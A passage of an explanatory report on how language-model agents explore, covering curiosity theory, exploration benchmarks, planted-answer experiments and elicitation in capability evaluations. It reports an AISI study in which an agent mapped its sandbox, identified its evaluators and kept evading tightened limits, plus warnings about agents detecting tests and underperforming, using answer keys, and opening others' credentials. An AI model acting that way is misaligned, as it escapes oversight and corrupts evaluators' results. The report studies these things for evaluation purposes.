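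An early version of r_i was the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action and earns more reward the larger its error, which draws it towards places it doesn't yet understand. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments on this reward alone. The agents still often made progress in the games. One discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, agents learned to stay alive, because losing all their lives took them back to a familiar and therefore unrewarding starting screen. In a nine-room maze, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had the prediction-error reward typically learned to find it every time.

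A well-known flaw of using prediction error as a reward is that an agent can't learn to predict random noise, so noise never stops being rewarding. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent stays in front of a television showing static. When Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. Hou and colleagues describe the flaw as a failure to distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that no amount of data can.

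The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error. Static then earns no reward, because the agent's predictions of it never improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward in 1991, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares them in a grid world where half the cells show a fixed pattern and half show random noise. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the predictable cells was 7.1 with the prediction-error reward and 2.9 with the learning-progress reward. The unavoidable error on the noisy cells is also about 7.1, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing about the predictable cells.

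### Whether language-model agents are curious

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that today's language-model agents have no curiosity of this kind, because a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed while it works. Developers can sample its outputs more randomly, search through many candidate outputs or feed it retrieved documents, but these methods only change what the model reads or how developers draw from its predictions. The function that turns text into predictions stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that such agents explore "stochastically" and want to reserve "curiosity" for systems that meet the first four commitments below. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody supplies the question.

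| Commitment | What it requires | Suggested behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Score its predictions against what happens |
| Update from interaction | Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes | Its error falls more than that of a control agent denied the observations |
| Act to learn | It chooses actions for how much they should improve its predictions | Between actions of similar use for the task it prefers the more informative, and the preference disappears when engineers remove the intrinsic signal |
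| Retain the improvement | What it learned outlasts the text it is currently reading | Accuracy survives a reset that spares its stored memory, but not one that wipes the memory too |
| Choose what to investigate | It sets its own questions | None |

Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious explorer predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one, and revises its hypotheses before choosing the next experiment.

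They answer three objections. The first is that a model's predictions already improve as it reads more text during a task. They accept that this may satisfy the first two commitments, but reply that the agent doesn't choose its actions based on the expected improvement, and that the improvement is lost when the text drops out of the model's context. The second is that agents with tools already interact with their surroundings. They consider interaction necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, since an agent can observe something without learning from it. The third is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. They reply that standard training does this between tasks, whereas a curious agent has to revise its predictions in response to what it has just seen.

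The argument is more convincing as a definition than as a finding about current agents. Amayuelas and colleagues say that where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the right verdict is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is weaker than their headline claim that the agents are not curious. The term "stochastic" also leaves out much purposeful behaviour. When Qwen3-8B had the odds for the boxes, its choices were far from arbitrary, since it usually checked the right box and stopped at the right moment. But it did so to win the prize, so it was not acting to learn in the sense of the third commitment.

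So an agent can have a strong exploratory drive and no curiosity. The first half of the third test would help evaluators tell the two apart. If an agent keeps opening files that cannot help with its task, the value of information doesn't explain this behaviour, and the evaluator should suspect habit, misjudgement or something closer to curiosity. A scaffold could also supply curiosity that the model lacks. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, an experimental system that meets the first four commitments without changing the model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them as results arrive, and uses their prediction errors to choose its next action.

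### Noticing, deciding, finding and using

Education research offers a finer division than skill and drive. In *Beyond Abilities*, Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993) argued that good thinking depends on three things: ability; inclination, which may come from motivation, habit or policy; and sensitivity to occasion, or noticing that a situation calls for a certain kind of thinking. They called the combination a "disposition", which is broader than what evaluators mean by the word. Their list of seven dispositions includes sustained intellectual curiosity.

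Ability and inclination are close to what evaluators call capability and disposition. Sensitivity is noticing when to use an ability, which people can fail to do even when they are able and willing. It matters most outside tests. *Intelligence in the Wild*, a later paper from the same Harvard research group, points out that people in everyday life have no carefully framed test to show them which intellectual task to attempt. An agent given a one-line instruction to fix a script is in the same position.

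Applied to exploring, the scheme suggests four steps.

| Step | In the backup task | Skill or inclination? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent registers that it lacks a fact and that a settings file may hold it | Sensitivity to occasion, which relies heavily on knowledge |
| Deciding to look | It opens the file or goes straight to editing | Mostly inclination, with skill in judging the gain |
| Finding | It reaches the right file and the right line | Skill |
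| Using | It changes the repair to fit what it read | Mostly skill, though an agent may disregard what it found |

Part of deciding to explore is deciding when to stop. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), which measures and trains what agents pursue without being asked, scores each transcript on which pieces of required evidence the agent retrieved and whether it stopped at the right time.

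Studies of failed runs support separating the steps. *ACCORD* (2026) distinguishes failures where an agent running GPT-5-mini never obtained the information it needed from those where it had the information and overlooked it. The first kind made up 8 of 30 failures on a benchmark of household tasks and 11 of 30 on a benchmark of everyday apps. In one recurring pattern, the agent finished what it could with the tools it had already seen and never checked whether the task called for others, which looks more like a failure to notice that it might need other tools than a reluctance to look for them.

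*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether eight frontier agents would ask users about standing rules that later tasks would depend on. Supplying the missing rules raised accuracy on those tasks by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, so the agents were good at using them. But they collected few rules themselves, even when the researchers prompted or forced them to ask. Because a forced agent doesn't choose whether to ask, its failure to get the rules more likely comes from not recognising what it needs to know than from reluctance to ask.

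The word "curiosity" can blur the difference between recognising something unexpected and investigating it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) defines "environmental curiosity" in one place as a capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations, and in another as a tendency to investigate them. Recognising them depends mainly on skill, and investigating them without a prompt depends mainly on inclination.

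If each step depends on the one before, the chance that the agent gets all the way through is a product:

P(uses the fact) = P(notices) × P(looks, if it notices) × P(finds, if it looks) × P(uses, if it finds)

The backup agent's 60% rate of opening the configuration file combines the first three terms. The agent might have noticed the need for the file in every trial and decided to look in 60% of them, or noticed the need in only 60% and always looked when it did. The engineer's extra sentence raised the rate to 99%, but it both drew attention to the supporting files and told the agent to read them, so the increase fits either explanation. Testing two other sentences separately would distinguish the explanations. "The script takes its settings from a separate file" helps the agent notice the need without telling it to look. "Look around as much as you like before editing" encourages looking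 without mentioning settings. If only the first sentence raised the rate to 99%, the agent was missing a cue that a more knowledgeable agent would have supplied for itself. If only the second did, the agent had the knowledge but wasn't ready to act on it without encouragement.

Whether the agent notices a boundary also matters. If it opened Dana's credentials file without recognising that the file was hers, s had no effect on its decision. Training the agent to give boundaries more weight would not stop it from opening such files until it could recognise a boundary.

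## Exploring on request, and finding things but ignoring them

When an evaluator tells an agent to explore, the agent has little left to decide, so the result mostly measures how well it searches. In tests of this kind in 2026, the best model found almost everything, while small models found less than a third. Other researchers gave agents ordinary tasks and left the complete answer where the agents would find it, but the agents often ignored it.

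### Coverage when looking is the whole job

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success by placing agents in three simulated worlds without giving them a task. ALFWorld is a household with furniture and objects, ScienceWorld is a house and yard with scientific equipment, and TextCraft is a world of raw materials and crafting recipes. The researchers prompted each agent to explore systematically, try actions instead of assuming their effects, and write up what it learned. Each agent had up to 100 steps and could stop whenever it judged it had seen enough.

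The score is Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or ECC. For each world, a program extracts a list of M checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. They include locations, objects, and actions that work on particular things, such as opening a drawer. If τ is the record of the exploration and c_i is a checkpoint, then

ECC(τ) = (1/M) · Σ 1[c_i ∈ τ]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the agent covered the checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. An agent that covers 30 of 40 checkpoints scores 75%. A program does the checking by matching text, so no language model has to judge the result. A room counts once the agent has received its description, but an action counts only if the agent performs it successfully.

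The table gives average coverage over the three worlds, with more detail for ScienceWorld. For the last column, Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's write-up to a second agent, always Qwen3-4B, and measured how much that agent's success rate on real tasks changed.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Steps in ScienceWorld | Coverage in ScienceWorld | Second agent's success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
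| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 97.8 | 89.3% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 50.8 | 38.7% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | 97.5 | 33.7% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 87.8 | 29.3% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task success | 18.8% | 43.4 | 12.9% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 63.4 | 32.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task success | 12.6% | 7.4 | 15.4% | −1.2 |

Notes from a poor explorer were worse than no notes at all.

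These scores still partly reflect disposition, because agents could stop early. GPT-4.1 used only half its steps in ScienceWorld, so it may have scored 38.7% because it couldn't find more or because it stopped too soon. An evaluator could find out which by making it use all 100 steps. LLaMA3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly every step, but LLaMA covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude covered 89.3%, so the gap between them is a difference in skill.

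The fall in coverage after training on task success is harder to interpret. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B went from 63 steps to 7. In one ALFWorld run, a task-trained model looked around the room once, declared itself done and scored zero. It then wrote that it needed to explore the environment. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, an evaluator would probably discard this run as a non-attempt, so it is no evidence of lost skill. But early stopping doesn't explain the whole fall, because in ALFWorld the task-trained Qwen3-4B took more steps than the original model (35.5 against 19.2) and still covered slightly less. Training on task success seems to have made the models less inclined to explore without a goal, and perhaps also worse at it.

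### What rewarding exploration changed

Ye and colleagues then used coverage itself as a reward. Their training method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts from the same starting point, eight in this case, and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. The researchers mixed runs rewarded for finishing a task with runs rewarded for coverage, usually in a five-to-one ratio.

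With this mixture, Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Letting the agents explore before each task raised the mixture-trained agent's average to 79.5% and lowered the task-only agent's to 73.5%, so only the agent with exploration training benefited. More exploration training was not always better. On ALFWorld, a model trained only to explore succeeded at 49.7% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for the untrained model and 90.5% for the five-to-one mixture. The mixture also held up best when the researchers moved objects, changed what an action required or added lookalike objects.

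The reward also increased exploration when nobody had told the agent to explore. In failed runs on ordinary tasks, Ye and colleagues found that information-seeking actions made up 1.0% of behaviour after task-only training and 7.5% after mixed training. The rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. So although skill at exploring and exploratory drive are separate, training one may well increase the other. It is unknown whether the extra exploration would stay within scope, because these simulated worlds contain nothing that an agent should leave alone.

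### Telling poor exploring from poor use

A low score on a task can mean that the agent never found what it needed, or that it found it and used it badly. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two with an oracle, a program that collects as much reward as possible using only what the agent has seen so far. Let R* be the highest reward available, R_o the oracle's reward and R the agent's own. Then

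exploration gap = R* − R_o

exploitation gap = R_o − R

and the two add up to the agent's total loss.

In the worked example, the highest available reward is 15. An agent follows the best route it knows and earns 9. The oracle, with the same knowledge, would also earn 9, so the whole loss of 6 comes from too little exploring. In the next episode the agent tries an unfamiliar passage and earns only 3, but it has now seen enough for the oracle to earn 12. The agent's total loss has doubled to 12, but its exploration gap has halved to 3. The other 9 is the reward it lost by exploring. An evaluator who recorded only the agent's reward would conclude that the agent had got worse.

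Grams and colleagues told agents to gather information about valuable objects in a grid of rooms. In the last episode, on a scale where 1 is the maximum reward, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.38 and o1-mini lost 0.43. These similar losses had nearly opposite causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an exploration gap of 0.29 and an exploitation gap of 0.09, while o1-mini had an exploration gap of 0.06 and an exploitation gap of 0.38. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method still works wherever someone can write the oracle, which is feasible for a grid of rooms but very hard for most real work.

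Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, avoid the need for an oracle by looking for moves that no reasonable strategy would include. Their agents cross a hidden grid map, where they must find subtasks and complete them in the right order to reach a goal. The subtasks have meaningless codes for names, so general knowledge doesn't help. An agent needs to explore if it has found nothing it can complete yet, and to go to the goal if the goal is ready. In most other situations either is acceptable. A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any square worth reaching.

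An agent could satisfy that rule by wandering back and forth between several such squares, so the researchers add a "stale score":

S = c + e + n

Here c counts the loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, and e and n count its uses of each passage and its visits to each square beyond the second. When several squares are worth reaching, a move that increases S is also an error.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while the logarithm of the exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. The design of the task explains part of this difference, since an agent can't find the goal without exploring.

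Their experiments with GPT-4.1 are more informative about causes. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploring raised the model's success rate from 63% to 80%. A scaffold that kept a running record of the squares and subtasks the model had seen raised the rate to 93%. Much of what looked like weak exploring was therefore weak record-keeping. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) found something similar in a simulated laboratory where agents had a fixed budget of noisy measurements. Three of five models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates, and they did so less when given a list of untried ones.

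Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but halfway through their runs, Gemini began spending a larger share of its steps exploring than Claude did. In one example, Claude kept to squares it had already seen, even though a route through unseen squares was at least as short, while Gemini kept exploring as it headed for the goal. Both models had the skill the task required, so the difference is one of disposition. A table of success rates would not show it.

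### An agent told to study its own sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, told an agent to explore in a setting much closer to a dangerous capability evaluation. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to outside systems. They asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, its only outside network access was a connection to language models.

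The agent identified the Institute by name and worked out the full name of the employee who was running it. It built a detailed picture of part of the Institute's cloud systems and an accurate chronology of its research themes. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was being evaluated.

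This result demonstrates a capability, since it shows that an agent can carry out reconnaissance on the systems around it when asked. It doesn't show how often an agent would do so unasked. It also shows a drawback of testing exploration at full strength, which is that the agent may work out from what it finds that it is being tested. AISI warns that such an agent may behave differently from usual or deliberately underperform. Removing identifying details may not help, since an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

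### Planted answers

Engländer and colleagues studied what agents do with useful information they did not expect. Their method, solution injection, puts the complete answer to a task into the agent's environment. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps). In the first two, the answer was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

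Each agent made n = 10 attempts at each task. An attempt counts as a discovery if one of the agent's commands brings the planted answer into the text it reads, and as an interaction if a command refers to the answer, for instance to open or run it. If c is the number of attempts with an interaction, then

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random contain no interaction, so interaction@k is the chance of at least one. Discovery@k is the same formula with c counting discoveries. If an agent opens the file in 3 of 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 0.30 and interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

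The table shows the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI; GLM-4.7; and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained further on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Discovery@1 | Interaction@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | up to 6.3% |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b in AppWorld, where it encountered the notice in 97.54% of runs but used the command in only 0.53%. Having the answer available raised its success rate only slightly in AppWorld (from 40.5% to 43.1%) and on SWE-Bench (from 45.9% to 46.9%), but more on Terminal-Bench (from 44.5% to 55.9%).

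In AppWorld, the prompt instructed the agent to run the help command, so the high discovery rate is not evidence of exploration. On Terminal-Bench, the default prompt instructed the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task, so the interaction rates do not measure unprompted curiosity. Even with that instruction, gpt-oss-120b did not interact with the file in 54% of the runs where it discovered it.

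Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the answers they discover in most runs where they find them. This holds for all three models on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but only for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where the other two models used the file in about 63% of the runs in which they found it.

The interaction rate also depends on k, the number of attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the rate for gpt-oss-120b was 37.1% with one attempt and 82.5% with ten. The single-attempt rate better indicates what the agent tends to do, while the ten-attempt rate is closer to what a malicious user could get from it by running it repeatedly.

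### What made agents use the answer more or less

Reasoning effort had a large effect on how often gpt-oss-120b used the answers it found on two benchmarks. When it came across the answer on Terminal-Bench, it used it 17.65% of the time with low effort, 36.68% with medium and 45.69% with high. On SWE-Bench, the interaction rate rose from 0.8% with low effort to 17.4% with high. In AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every effort level.

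Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. With no instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the answer in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to begin by exploring raised this to 29.3%, and adding "Be curious" raised it only to 30.1%. Telling it to investigate every file, which became the default prompt, produced the 37.1%. This prompt also gave the highest success rate on the original benchmark without planted answers, 44.5% compared with 40.0%.

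Extra tools had the opposite effect. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents on SWE-Bench a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line, in every configuration the agents became less likely to use an answer they had come across. In one scaffold, the interaction rate of gpt-oss-120b fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. The editor also improved performance on the original tasks, from 5.8% to 50.8% in that scaffold. The researchers state that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best, but this is true only when they vary the prompt, not when they vary the tools. An agent with a good editor has less need to look around, so it can explore little and still be highly competent.

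Training made models more likely to use the planted answer in some cases and less likely in others. The researchers trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broad range of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but was less likely to use the planted answer even once in ten attempts (26.9% against 41.5%). On SWE-Bench, however, training on software tasks made the model more likely to use the answer than training on terminal tasks did. Three attempts to teach models to use unexpected information by training them on example runs made no difference. Ye and colleagues did increase exploration through training, but they rewarded it directly and measured how much of the environment an agent covered, so the results don't conflict.

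### Capability or tendency?

The two words that Engländer and colleagues use for environmental curiosity, "capability" and "tendency", lead to different predictions, which their data can test.

If agents lack only the tendency to explore, a small push should be enough, and some results fit this. When instructed to look for the solution file and run it, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs. When the researchers inserted a message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant, the interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. So the agent can use the answer. But the instruction identified the file in advance, and the message prompted the agent to think at the moment of discovery, so neither result shows that the agent could have recognised the file as important by itself.

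If agents lack the capability, general encouragement should do little and extra computation should help more. The results roughly fit this prediction: an instruction covering every file left the interaction rate at 37.1%, while extra reasoning more than doubled the rate of use after discovery. But extra reasoning could also change a disposition, since an agent that writes more has more chances to comment on what it sees. The failed training attempts are weak evidence for either explanation.

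The agents' written reasoning gives a more direct view. A language model, GLM-4.7, classified the runs in which an agent found the answer but didn't use it, based on the three turns after each discovery. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them. The results for gpt-oss-120b were as follows.

| Written response to the answer | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-Bench |
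|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 50.0% | 78.3% | 96.8% |
| Mention, but no plan to look into it | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Rejection as a suspected trap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rejection in favour of its own approach | 4.9% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Plan to use it, never carried out | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SWE-Bench, this looks like a failure to notice. Terminal-Bench is less clear, because the agent mentioned the file in nearly half of the unused cases. But mentioning the file doesn't prove that the agent saw why it mattered. In one AppWorld run, for example, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone app.

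Exploratory drive is partly a capability and partly a disposition. gpt-oss-120b is plainly capable of using the answer. Its skill at recognising an unexpected answer as relevant is unreliable, but improves with more reasoning. Whether the agent then investigates depends partly on its disposition, most clearly when it names the file and moves on. An interaction rate combines all of these, so evaluators shouldn't report it as a measure of capability or disposition alone. It may not measure curiosity either, since Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by how a system computes rather than by what it does.

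### Whether ignoring the answer could be restraint

An agent that finds a file called "solution" during a test might have good reason to leave it alone. Running an answer key is cheating in an exam, and many evaluators would count it as exploiting a flaw in the test, though in an ordinary workplace it would be fine to use a colleague's finished script. Engländer and colleagues treat using the solution as the desirable outcome, so an agent that ignored it to avoid cheating would score badly on their measure.

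Their data suggest that scruples explain little of the result. The judge found no case where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 rejected the answer as a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice, but the file names provide a separate check. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file in 37.1% of runs when it was named "solution.sh" and in 37.5% when it was named "README.md", the usual name for a file of instructions that anyone may read. An agent avoiding an answer key should have opened "README.md" more often. More reasoning also led to more use of the planted file, although it would have given an agent with scruples more opportunity to think of reasons to hold back.

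The measure doesn't distinguish restraint from inattention. An agent that recognises an answer key and chooses not to use it gets the same score as one that never notices it. The score is also the same whether an agent opens the file and tells the user about it or runs it without telling them. Evaluators could separate these cases by recording whether the agent opened the file, ran it and reported it. The distinction matters in dangerous capability evaluations because a low rate of use may look like good behaviour when the agent has merely overlooked something. Inattention is poor protection, since higher reasoning effort alone removed much of it on Terminal-Bench.

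### Newer models in changed environments

Engländer and colleagues tested models that are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The most similar later test is in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). It includes more recent models, though it isn't a replication, and it has no answer key, so restraint can't explain a failure. The researchers start with a task that an agent can solve and change something the solution relied on, for instance by making a writable folder read-only. The task remains solvable, but nobody tells the agent about the change.

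They compare success on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task with a description of the change added to the instructions:

share of the loss recovered = (P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

If a change cut an agent's success rate from 90% to 60%, and describing the change to the agent raised it to 80%, the agent would have recovered two-thirds of the loss. The remaining third would be due to trouble adapting to a change it knew about.

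On the largest of their three sets of tasks, the changes cut GPT-5.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5% and gpt-oss-120b's from 78.6% to 29.4%. GPT-5.5 probably had an advantage, because Singh and colleagues used it to create the changed tasks and kept only those it could solve at least once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such advantage, fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. Newer models therefore lose less than gpt-oss-120b, but still lose a good deal.

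Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial share of the loss. The transcripts suggest that agents often came across evidence of the change without being told, and that the more adaptable ones were better at using it to diagnose the problem and make a new plan. Weaker agents more often repeated what had already failed and stopped early. As with the planted answers, the agents often found the information they needed but failed to recognise what it meant for their task.

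## Elicitation: when weak exploring counts as a failed test

When an agent edits a script without reading its settings and gets the repair wrong, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent was unable to do better or the test failed to bring out what it could do. Evaluators call the second case under-elicitation, and they try hard to avoid it in dangerous capability evaluations because it makes a model look safer than it is.

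### Fixable failures and real limits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published detailed rules for this decision in its guidelines for testing autonomous agents (METR, 2024). The goal is to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of extra prompting, tooling and training. Evaluators first fix the failures they can on a set of practice tasks, then run the real test and sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

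| Kind of failure | Criterion | Examples that bear on exploring | What the evaluator does in the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly all tasks | Giving up with plenty of budget left; using only a few of the tools provided | Fixes it and reruns or resumes the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for this task but may cause trouble on others | Guessing instead of looking something up; looking up what the model already knows; dropping an approach too easily | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the practice tasks and lets later failures stand |
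| Real | No obvious fix exists | Struggling to use information from earlier in the run; lacking a hint that only one task needs | Lets it stand, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |

Giving up early is therefore a spurious failure. Guessing instead of looking is usually a tradeoff, because no simple instruction about looking things up suits every task. For example, an agent told always to look will waste its budget on facts it already knows.

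In the backup example, the agent edited the script blindly in 40 of 100 trials. METR's rules would allow an evaluator to treat those failures as spurious, rerun the test with the sentence about reading the supporting files, and report a success rate of 94%. They would also allow another evaluator to try a general fix on the practice tasks, find that it didn't carry over, and report 57%.

METR also gives two signs that a failure of disposition is spurious: an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and it recurs in the same direction. The blind edits show both signs, since anyone could see that the agent never opened the settings, and it always erred by looking too little. But if the same agent read files needlessly on other tasks, the evaluator would have to call the failure a tradeoff rather than spurious.

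METR calls these rules informed guesses, and when it published them it had not tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct. It also acknowledges that the method overestimates a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimates it if they miss limits that were easy to fix. METR still uses this approach. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then running each task in a larger set six times. Afterwards, staff check for cheating and for runs that needed a bigger budget.

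The UK government's guidance is less specific about where ability ends. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* requires evaluators to detect and fix "egregious failures" and exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance. The institute's case study, *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*, illustrates such failures. Nine models attempted each of 71 hacking challenges ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did not engage with the task and mostly repeated a refusal. The researchers concluded that they couldn't comment on whether it could solve tasks it hadn't attempted. Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding non-attempts is based on the same reasoning.

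Three other models started and then stopped after declaring the task impossible, giving the user instructions, or summarising their progress. The AI Security Institute calls these "eventual soft refusals". In a scan of ten unsolved tasks, the newest model from each of the two developers almost never did this. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would have solved, so the transcripts alone are not enough to distinguish fixable failures from real limits.

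Transcripts can at least rule out faults in the environment, which *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends addressing first. In the paper's worked example, a model scored unexpectedly low on 40 hacking challenges. The logs showed that the agent sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals in other wording.

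Developers describe elicitation in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the developer promises to use fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, optimised prompts and whichever tools will maximise performance. The framework ties this effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. The reviewers scored this part of the framework at 75% and wanted more detail about those resources. The quoted passage lists methods but gives no rule for deciding when a remaining failure reflects a real lack of capability. Outside evaluators may also have to rely on what developers tell them. METR based its conclusion about the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

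*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to elicit capabilities to the level that their objective requires, which isn't always the highest possible score. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It leaves tests of agents and of propensity to other guides, so it doesn't settle how to score an agent that never explores.

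### From instructions to fine-tuning

The simplest instruction is to keep going. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, whenever a model wrote text without requesting an action, the scaffold inserted an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Three of the nine models requested an action in fewer than 75% of their messages, so they received many of these reminders, which used up budget and may have cluttered their context. METR suggests telling the agent how much of its budget remains and reminding it to check its answer. Neither kind of message includes guidance on what to look for.

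Hints go further because they supply facts. METR accepts general hints, such as today's date or how the tools work, because the same text can go into every prompt. If a model lacks a fact that only one task requires, METR counts that as a real limit.

Evaluators can test whether a hint is general by trying it on tasks they haven't looked at. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends exploring a model's behaviour by hand on two to five items, tuning prompts on about 70–80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final result. It also recommends recording every change and its effect. A hint about the configuration folder might work well on the task that inspired it, but it wouldn't help with a new task where the clue is in a log file.

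An agent's tools limit what it can explore. The AI Security Institute lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access among the tools that can raise performance. But a more specialised scaffold is not necessarily better. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's coding scaffold outperformed METR's default ones for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Better tools can even reduce exploring, as the file editor did when agents came across planted answers.

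Allowing more attempts makes up for a weak tendency to explore. If the backup agent opens the configuration file in 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.40⁵ ≈ 0.99

That matches the 99% it reached when told to read the supporting files. Similarly, an 8% chance of opening Dana's credentials becomes 57% over ten attempts. A best-of-ten score suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but in a defended network each failed attempt might raise an alarm.

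Evaluators can also make each attempt longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens (the small units of text they process) on five benchmarks. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving as they neared the 50-million-token limit, so even their scores at that budget understated what they could do.

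A bigger budget only helps an agent that keeps searching. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct and let them try again. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31.0% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ended because it ran out of tokens. By METR's criteria, giving up with budget left counts as a spurious failure. But after each wrong answer, the researchers had invited the models to try a substantially different approach, so some of them may have had no better idea.

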